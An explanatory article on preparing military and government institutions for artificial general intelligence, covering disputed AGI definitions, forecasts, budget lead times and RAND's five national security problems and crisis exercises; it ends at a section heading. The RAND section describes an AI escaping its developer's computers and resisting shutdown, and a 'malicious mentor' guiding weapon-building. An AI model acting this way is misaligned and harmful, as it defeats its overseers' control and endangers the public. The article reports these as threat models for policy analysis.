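# Preparing military and governance institutions for artificial general intelligence

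## What it means to prepare for artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Governments and armed forces prepare for it by deciding in advance who will act if such a system appears, what evidence they will act on, and what legal powers and funding they will have. Preparation covers their own use of the technology, especially in war, and its use by a rival state or a terrorist group. It also covers loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it.

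Planners have no agreed test for whether AGI has arrived, and in September 2026 senior figures at two of the AI industry's most important companies claimed that it already had. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concedes that no one knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible or whether people could control it. It argues that policymakers should take precautions against the worst outcomes anyway, because it may be too late by the time these questions are answered.

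### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. Writers set the bar at different heights. CNAS describes a system more capable than every human at everything. Tim Genewein, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compares machines with organisations instead: in an essay that a Russian technology site summarised in *Что будет после AGI* (2026), superintelligence is AI that consistently outperforms large teams of specialists on tasks that take people years. Genewein thinks that AGI might get there largely through speed and numbers, since a developer with one such system could run a great many copies, though he does not claim that more copies would supply every missing ability. If he is right, a plan for AGI may soon have to serve as a plan for superintelligence. (Since September 2026 the US executive branch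 has used "Super Intelligence", with capitals, as its official name for AI of every kind, so an American official who uses the phrase need not mean anything superhuman.)

Transformative AI is any AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. A system with large gaps in its abilities might still transform an economy, and one that passed every test of general intelligence might have little effect for years if organisations had not worked out how to use it.

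### One model, several verdicts

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer worked as a trigger in the company's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

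Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. He had made the same claim in March, when he took AGI to mean the ability to create a billion-dollar company. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he did not mention that benchmark this time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang might have a financial reason to make the claim, since he sells the chips. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the day of Huang's post.

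Whether Huang was right depends on which published definition of AGI a planner uses. OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, defines AGI in terms of jobs, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* cites the Charter alongside OpenAI's own figures, in which Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. These scores are impressive for unsupervised work, but they are far from showing that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, as the Charter's definition requires.

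*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, regardless of its economic effects. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human cognition, adapts the tests psychologists give to people, and awards up to ten points for each ability, so that 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from recent experience. A model with that zero and perfect marks for everything else would score 90%. A planner using this scale could therefore conclude that a system was not AGI even if it had already transformed cyber warfare.

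By one account, AGI is already several years old. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it came when machines acquired language, because a model that can converse can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He treats generality and ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but not very good.

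Even on a single test, a model's score can depend heavily on the test conditions. ARC Prize, a non-profit, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places a system in unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when additional software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions. The higher figure spread quickly, often alongside the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model under the stricter conditions. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistaken comparison. ARC Prize regards the result as a major milestone but does not claim that Astra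 is AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world mostly lacks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes the comparison more formally. It tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions that count task performance. It did not hold under three other families of definition, and it could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the result is more an illustration than a finding. The preprint's political point, that whoever sets the definition also determines when a regulation or contract clause takes effect, is harder to dismiss.

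The debate has since extended to superintelligence. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that a day later independent mathematicians said several checking programs had accepted every step. Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that machines still could not drive the way a 17-year-old learns to in twenty hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) adds that neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed threshold.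 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested a newer Anthropic model against his own standard, parity with most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he concludes that the model "almost" meets it. The model produced a research paper better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, but it was 182 pages long because the model had cut nothing.

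Economic effects suggest a different answer again. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looks for signs of transformative AI in real interest rates (the return on government bonds after inflation), which should rise by about one percentage point for each point of extra growth. He told Roytburg that Astra had barely moved them. But bond markets can misjudge a technology, and a defence ministry that waited for rates to rise might learn of a new weapon late.

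Officials can still plan while the definition of AGI is disputed, but the dispute suggests tying plans to particular abilities and effects. A model that can break into well-defended networks on its own is a problem for officials whether or not they call it AGI. The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI at RAND, an American research organisation, likewise aims to get past disagreements over definitions and study real-world implications.

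### The parts of a preparedness plan

A usable plan has seven parts: a scenario, warning signs, a trigger, a responsible body, legal authority, resources and rehearsal. For example, the United States rewrote its rules for accidents at nuclear power reactors after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The *scenario* was a release of radioactive material over nearby towns. The *warning signs* were instrument readings, such as falling coolant levels or rising radiation. The *trigger* was a reading that crossed a threshold fixed beforehand. The operator then had to declare one of four classes of emergency and be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes. Those authorities were the *responsible body* for protecting the public, and state emergency law gave them the *legal authority* to order people to shelter or leave. *Resources* included sirens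 and radiation monitors, concentrated within about ten miles of a large reactor. Every two years the plant and its neighbours held a full *rehearsal* in front of federal evaluators.

Each part of preparation is harder to supply for AGI. Engineers know how a reactor core fails, but nobody has seen an AGI crisis, and the scenario has to allow for very different arrival dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on recent forecasts, Mowshowitz rejects any plan that assumes superintelligence will not arrive in 2027, and any plan that would fail with no fallback if it arrives later.

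Warning signs of dangerous AI can appear sooner than forecasters expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, says that over three decades people had named a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as the obvious sign of dangerously advanced AI; a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement, which names no office that had committed to act when the sign appeared. A mathematical proof may never have been a good indicator of danger, but even a good indicator is not a trigger until a response is attached to it.

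OpenAI's handling of Astra's hacking skills comes closer, because an observable ability set off a response. The company's internal safety framework has a threshold called Critical, which a model crosses when it can find unknown software flaws and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. OpenAI judged that Astra had crossed it and restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users, Business Standard reports. However, OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, applied it and chose the response.

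Legal authority is easy to leave out of a plan because the plan can seem complete without it. Unless a statute lets officials demand information from a developer or halt a system, they can only ask the developer to cooperate. Rehearsals tend to expose such gaps, and they are also the most advanced part of preparation. RAND says it has run hundreds of simulations of AI-driven disruption.

### Which institutions could act

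Defence ministries and armed forces can buy AI systems, decide how commanders may use them, harden their own networks and plan for an enemy with better ones. In most democracies they have little power over domestic civilian companies. Intelligence agencies can follow foreign laboratories, watch for model theft and warn leaders that a rival is pulling ahead, though the law usually limits what they may collect on their own citizens and firms.

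When a crisis involves several departments, the staff around the head of government, such as the National Security Council in Washington, decides which department is responsible. These staffs can convene people quickly and put a decision before a leader the same day, but they have few resources of their own and cannot create new legal powers. Legislatures can create those powers, appropriate money, and compel officials or companies to report. They seldom do any of this during a crisis, which is the main reason to settle authority early.

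Technical institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute test advanced models for dangerous abilities and can supply the measurements that a trigger depends on. Much of their work relies on developers agreeing to give them access, and an institute that finds something alarming generally has to persuade another part of government to act. Alliances and international bodies move at the pace their members allow. Alliances such as NATO can share warnings, set common standards and rehearse together. International bodies can give rivals a place to negotiate and, if states consent, might one day inspect compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

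### Why private developers complicate the picture

Private companies build and own the most capable AI models, whereas states built and owned the first nuclear weapons. The companies therefore see the warning signs first. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous open question in mathematics, and credited it to an internal model more capable than Astra. OpenAI was already working with this stronger model while outsiders were still debating whether Astra was AGI.

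Companies also have their own reasons to speak or stay quiet. According to the Associated Press text in HeadTopics' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Solved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he found his proof late on a Sunday night. He then messaged Anthropic's chief executive about his "ability to announce", because the company was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. He announced the proof on Friday, the day after the sale. A few days' delay over a theorem harmed nobody, but the same delay in reporting a model that had escaped its operators' control could be dangerous. A reactor operator in that position would have a legal deadline measured in minutes.

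Outside inspection can narrow the gap. Mowshowitz writes that many people revised their forecasts after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported from inside Anthropic in 2026. He complains that they should have believed the companies' own statements months earlier. He may be right, but a government can hardly base an emergency power on the word of a firm with a financial stake in what it says, so officials have reason to seek their own access before they need it.

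### Five questions for any plan

The same five questions apply to a statute, a military directive and a think tank's proposal.

1. **What does it assume?** A plan may depend on an early or a late arrival, on a particular country getting there first, or on a period of visible warning.
2. **Who acts?** The answer should be an office that exists, or one that somebody has the power and money to create.
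3. **With what power?** An official may be able to command, to spend, to withhold a contract or only to request.
4. **By when?** This covers the formal deadline and also the lead time, the interval between deciding on a measure and having it work.
5. **What would show that it works?** An exercise that officials could fail is better evidence than a published strategy, and so is a test by someone outside the organisation.

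## How soon AGI might arrive and how long preparation takes

Whether a measure will be ready in time depends on when AGI arrives and how long the measure takes to work. Forecasts of AGI's arrival range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. Lead times are better understood, and officials can influence them.

### How METR measures progress

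METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve relating the length of a task to the system's chance of completing it. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half.

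A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work alone, and it does not mean that the system can do any two-hour job. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals come to each task without background knowledge, so the horizon is closer to what a new hire could do than an experienced employee. Every task has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. Most military staff work is messy, and METR found that AI systems did worse on messier work.

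The measure is also running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) announced a larger set of tasks in January. But by May, when it added results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures, including METR's horizon. Progress on three of them had sped up compared with a single straight-line trend from 2023 onward, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two separate straight lines fitted best, which suggests that the pace changed once. Forecasters need more evidence before assuming that it will keep increasing.

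### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Several forecasters thought they had that evidence in November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI's contribution to the research explained perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

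METR's estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this figure comes from informal polls and interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

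A government watching only public models could have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that it appears only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Even inside access leaves some questions open. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

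### What each forecast is about

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, concentrates on the automation of AI research. Its earliest milestone is the automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for that event from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A median date is one by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.)

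A more advanced milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Of the project's milestones, automating all white-collar work comes closest to AGI as most people understand it, and it exceeds many definitions of AGI.

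The project's dates come from several extrapolations. If "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running, keeps improving at the recent rate, a superhuman researcher arrives around July or September 2027. Extending workers' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These results are not fully independent, since several rely on recent data from Anthropic. The model had also given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, and the group is not sure why it went wrong.

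How soon AGI arrives depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves. In *2027*, the blogger therandomarchivist reports that AI performance on TasteVal, a benchmark of experimental judgement, doubled about every three months by one measure and every 14.6 months by a stricter one. If the stricter measure is the better guide, a 2027 arrival looks early. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that small differences in how fast exponential progress accelerates can move the date a long way.

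Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and for the "first general AI system". In late July 2026, before METR's November report, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the stronger one. For the weak version, a single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on school mathematics, resolve ambiguous pronouns and explore an old Atari game. The stronger version has to do several harder things, including assembling a model car from its instructions, so slow progress in robotics could delay it even if AI had already transformed intellectual work.

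The longest forecast comes from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel's definition of AGI was AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median forecast was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The panel thought that was 80% likely, so its overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. Lee contrasts this forecast with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction fairly.

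The panel's date deserves some scepticism. Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. However, predicting benchmark scores well for 18 months does not show that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive.

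Company leaders are also shortening their forecasts quickly. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI was five to ten years away. In October 2026, he said it was two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments pay attention. His colleague Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. In the defence press, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) told readers of Defense One that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

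### How long institutions take

The Pentagon plans most of its spending about two years before the money arrives. For fiscal year 2029, which begins on 1 October 2028, the armed services would normally propose their programmes in the summer of 2027, the president would send a budget to Congress in early 2028, and Congress would have until October to pass it. An idea that missed the summer proposals would usually wait another year. Congress often misses the deadline and passes a stopgap law, which generally forbids new programmes. In an emergency, the department can move existing money with the consent of congressional committees, and Congress can vote extra funds within weeks, but the department would still need time to train people and obtain finished equipment.

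Each budget comes with a five-year spending plan, the Future Years Defense Program. Only the first year is a request for money, and the other four are projections that the department revises annually.

Major weapons take much longer. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the Pentagon's largest programmes expected to take almost 12 years on average from their formal start to deliver even an initial capability. Prototypes and equipment that is nearly ready can follow a faster legal route, which has a target of five years.

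A defence secretary can sign a memorandum in a day, but a full directive has to go through every office it affects, which commonly takes months. Directives also stay in force for years. The Pentagon did not replace its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons until January 2023. Hiring specialists is also slow. US federal agencies have recently taken about 100 days on average to fill a post, and in late 2024 even the fastest 90% of Top Secret clearances took about eight months on average. Congress can set a deadline by statute, as it has for a Pentagon committee on advanced AI, but a deadline does not by itself speed up any of these steps.

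### The chance that AGI comes first

A simple model connects the forecasts to the lead times. Suppose that the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, and call the median wait *m*. The chance that AGI has still not arrived is one half after *m* years, one quarter after 2*m* years, and so on, as in radioactive decay. After *L* years it is 2^(−*L*/*m*). The chance that AGI arrives before a measure with lead time *L* is therefore

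1 − 2^(−*L*/*m*).

A median wait of two years roughly matches Hassabis's forecast, six years matches the forecast from the harder Metaculus question, and 24 years matches the expert panel's forecast. The lead times below are round figures.

| Measure | Lead time | Median wait of 2 years | Median wait of 6 years | Median wait of 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and clearing a specialist | 1 year | 29% | 11% | 3% |
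| A new item in the defence budget | 2 years | 50% | 21% | 6% |
| Rapid procurement | 5 years | 82% | 44% | 13% |
| A major weapon programme | 12 years | 98% | 75% | 29% |

A defence ministry has little influence over the median wait for AGI, *m*, but it can often reduce the time preparation takes, *L*. If the median wait is six years, cutting a procurement from five years to two, perhaps by agreeing designs and contracts beforehand, reduces the chance of finishing after AGI arrives from 44% to 21%.

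A planner who does not know which of the three medians to believe should average the chances they imply. With equal weight on each, a measure that takes two years to put in place has about a 25% chance of being ready only after AGI arrives, and two-thirds of that chance comes from the shortest forecast. Early dates can therefore have the most influence on a decision even when the planner thinks they are probably wrong.

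The model assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI, but if AI is speeding up its own development, that chance is rising. For a given median, this makes AGI less likely than the table suggests over periods shorter than the median, and more likely over longer ones. A run of disappointing years could instead lower the estimated chance, by showing that the remaining problems are harder than people thought. The model also leaves out deliberate slowdowns and the possibility that AGI never arrives, and it treats lead times as exact, although government projects tend to overrun. It also treats AGI as a single event. A system that falls short of AGI could still do great damage, and a measure that arrives six months late might still be useful, especially if organisations adopt AI slowly.

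### Does 2035 fall within the next budget cycle?

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the Pentagon has little time to prepare. He takes forecasts from four technology executives, the latest of which is 2030, and doubles the time until that date to allow for their optimism. He therefore estimates that AGI will arrive by 2035, which he says "falls within the Department of Defense's next five-year budgetary cycle".

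The next five-year plan, in the usual sense of the phrase, does not include fiscal 2035. The plan due with the fiscal 2028 budget should run from 2028 to 2032, and 2035 would first appear in the plan due with the 2031 budget, in early 2030. Lacey could instead mean the next five years that do not overlap with the current plan. If the current plan covers 2027 to 2031, those years are 2032 to 2036, which include 2035, but the Pentagon could change course in several annual budgets before then.

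Lacey's "most pessimistic" date is the most pessimistic of only four executives' forecasts, and the expert panel's median is 15 years later than his doubled figure. Still, his worry that preparation could take too long is sound for large weapons. A programme that started today and took 12 years would deliver in 2038, three years too late if AGI arrives in 2035. Lacey thinks the exact date matters little, since he expects AI specialised for war to reach a similar level anyway.

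### Acting early or late

Institutions have reason to act early because preparing too late could do far more harm than preparing unnecessarily. Suppose officials can begin a two-year measure now or in a year. Delay hurts them only if AGI arrives in the third year, when a measure begun now would be ready but a delayed one would not. Under the constant-chance model, the probability of this is about 15%, 9% or 3% for median waits of 2, 6 and 24 years. Waiting makes sense only if it saves more than that share of the harm the measure would have prevented. Even on the longest forecast, starting now is worthwhile if the harm prevented is more than about 37 times what a year's delay would save. A small team of cleared analysts might well meet that standard, but a new class of warship justified by AGI alone probably would not.

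Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, makes a stronger argument for preparing quickly. In lectures published in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. He would probably slow development now, until developers and governments have the security and governance needed to stop it later. If he is right about the speed, officials who wait for clearer evidence could run out of time to act on it.

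How well a rule works often depends on when officials adopt it, which the calculation leaves out. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Within a year, developers of reasoning models were also raising performance by using more computing power when a model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. METR's horizon would also have made a poor legal trigger, because a statute that took effect at 40 hours would now depend on a measurement that METR considers unreliable. Early rules can also stay in force after they stop being useful, because the firms and offices that have adapted to them may resist change.

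Hassabis takes this objection further, saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". But The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) also cites reports that he expects a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raise their standards. If he is right about the timing of both the incident and AGI, a legislature that waited to understand the technology before drafting a rule could easily finish after both had occurred. His objection is a strong argument against detailed technical requirements, but a much weaker one against learning what developers have built.

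The measures that best withstand both arguments are useful before AGI, take a long time to build and do not depend on a particular kind of model. Specialists with security clearances who can test AI systems meet all three conditions. So does a legal right to inspect unreleased models, because it takes time to enact and inspectors can change their tests as the technology changes. A law can set an official's powers while leaving the technical threshold to an agency that reviews it every few months. Officials can also draft emergency orders, negotiate contracts and rehearse decisions in advance without committing to the full expense. Mowshowitz's requirement that a plan work whether AGI arrives early or late is a reason to commit in stages like this.

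Some physical investments qualify too. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues that once intelligence is abundant, the bottleneck will be turning designs into working weapons. An AGI might design an aircraft in minutes, but engineers would still have to test its materials, fly prototypes and retool a factory. He wants more laboratories and test ranges, factories that can switch quickly between designs, and satellite links that return battlefield data to the designers. The armed forces could use all of these now, and building them would take years if work began only after AGI arrived.

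Lavelle also recommends building the capacity to mass-produce drones before the software to fly them well exists, so that the hardware will be ready when it does. This is riskier because the software might need a different aircraft. Factories that can change designs would keep their value in that case, but a production line built around one model or a warehouse full of finished drones might not.

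## RAND's five security problems and its crisis exercises

In February 2025, RAND researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd sorted the possible dangers of AGI into five national security problems: decisive new weapons, systemic shifts in power, non-experts able to make weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with their own agency, and instability. RAND has also run simulated AI crises with officials and analysts to find out which plans and tools they would want but lack.

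Mitre, who had directed the Pentagon's work on the 2018 National Defense Strategy, presented the list to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he asked the senators what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% in the field.

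### The five problems

A *wonder weapon* gives the first state to have it a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's networks that a single attack would leave the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. He calls this a "splendid first cyber strike", adapting Cold War strategists' phrase for a nuclear attack that destroys the other side's weapons before it can launch them. The problem is hard because there might be little warning. Intelligence agencies can watch shipyards and missile tests, but the decisive step towards a wonder weapon could be a training run inside a data centre.

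Mitre acknowledged in a talk that June that no such weapon yet existed, according to *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary by SMA, a Pentagon research programme. A country that lost its cyber forces would still have its missiles, so a decisive strike would have to disable much more than those forces. Cyberattacks could nevertheless become more powerful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), Sulmeyer argues that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on the strategic effects of cyber operations, and that AI will ease the shortage.

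*Systemic shifts* in power come from using AGI widely, whoever invents it. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation to argue that adopting a technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. The British navy built the first aircraft carriers, for example, but the American and Japanese navies went further with them. Similarly, a country with the best AI models could fall behind a rival whose officers used ordinary ones better. AGI could also change the balance between hiding and finding, precision and mass, or central and delegated command. If AI could pick a submarine out of ocean noise, a country that relied on submarines for its nuclear deterrent would lose much of its security without a battle. Nobody can tell in advance which side of each balance AGI will favor.

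*Empowered non-experts* are people who could make a dangerous weapon only with an AI's help. Mitre imagines a "malicious mentor" that explains each step and puts it in context, perhaps for someone writing destructive software. He concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is very different from building one, but AI agents that carry out tasks themselves could narrow that gap.

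RAND's later work on hacking suggests how quickly that could happen. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, commissioned by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. AI help made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. But that reassuring result was out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. The change does not carry over directly to biological weapons, which also require materials and skilled laboratory work.

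*Artificial entities* are AI systems independent enough to count as actors in their own right. Mitre's example is an AGI with advanced programming skills that breaks out of its developer's computers and acts across the internet. It might cause harm by accident, because its goals differ from those its designers intended. It might also resist being turned off, since it could not achieve its goals if it stopped running. Governments would struggle to deter such an entity because it has no territory or population to threaten. Cutting off the networks it uses would also cut off the people who depend on them.

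*Instability* can begin before anyone has built AGI, because leaders in a race between states act on what they think a rival is about to have. A government that wrongly believed its rival was months from a wonder weapon might attack first, and that belief would be hard to correct because laboratories keep their progress secret.

### Judging a strategy by the list

Mitre told the senators that the five problems could serve as a rubric for the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy. An evaluator would check what the strategy does about each problem. For example, a strategy devoted to building AI weapons faster than China might deal thoroughly with wonder weapons but offer nothing against a terrorist who uses AI as a malicious mentor.

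In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre recommends that national security officials learn what the technology can do, experiment with it on suitable networks, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. Understanding the technology should help with all five security problems. Experiments should help the armed forces adopt AI, and contingency plans are most useful against an artificial entity or a surprise weapon. But nothing in the advice would directly reassure a rival, and Mitre's suggestion that officials look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" might alarm one.

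In the talk that SMA summarised, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem can set back another. Suppose American officials learn that China has begun a crash programme to build AGI, and respond by giving the leading American laboratory public money, faster permits for power stations and access to classified data. This makes China less likely to be first with a decisive weapon.

However, Chinese leaders can see the money and the power stations but not how close the laboratory is to a weapon. The more firmly they believe that the first country to reach AGI could disarm the second, the stronger their reason to sabotage the laboratory or attack before it finishes. The measure has eased the weapons problem for the United States but worsened instability. It may also worsen other problems on the list, because a laboratory in a hurry has less time to check that it can control its model, and a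 model trained on classified weapons data would give anyone who stole it better help with building weapons.

The measure's value depends largely on whether being first brings a lasting advantage. If it does, the United States may have good reason to accept more tension, but if China could catch up within months, the United States would have taken the risk for very little. The five problems help an official notice this choice but are not weighted, so two people could apply them carefully and still reach opposite conclusions.

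A later paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to setting priorities. It argues that people need to build a way of living with AI that preserves their meaningful agency, and that they can do so only if the competing powers remain stable enough. On this view, a measure that increases instability also endangers work on the other problems, so it needs an unusually good justification.

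### How the exercises work

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI runs a series of tabletop exercises called Day After AGI, in which players talk through a scripted crisis as if they were the decision-makers. The format comes from exercises RAND researchers developed in the 1990s to study nuclear proliferation. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) doubt that the US government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, and want to know beforehand what the people handling them will need.

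In the American games, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials who meet without the president to prepare recommendations. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each game lasts two hours, needs no preparation and takes 10 to 16 players. Players represent a department's interests but need not imitate its head.

Each exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend one to the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and afterwards the players reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards to what the government could have done before the crisis began.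 RAND analysts then go through the notes from each session to identify the judgements that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the playbooks (response plans written in advance) they lacked.

Girven, a researcher at the centre, wrote in October 2025 that it had run 52 games based on nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at about 13 players a game. The centre has since run many more. Its reports on three American scenarios cover 20 games, and a fourth report covers three games in Europe.

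### Deciding who is responsible for an attack

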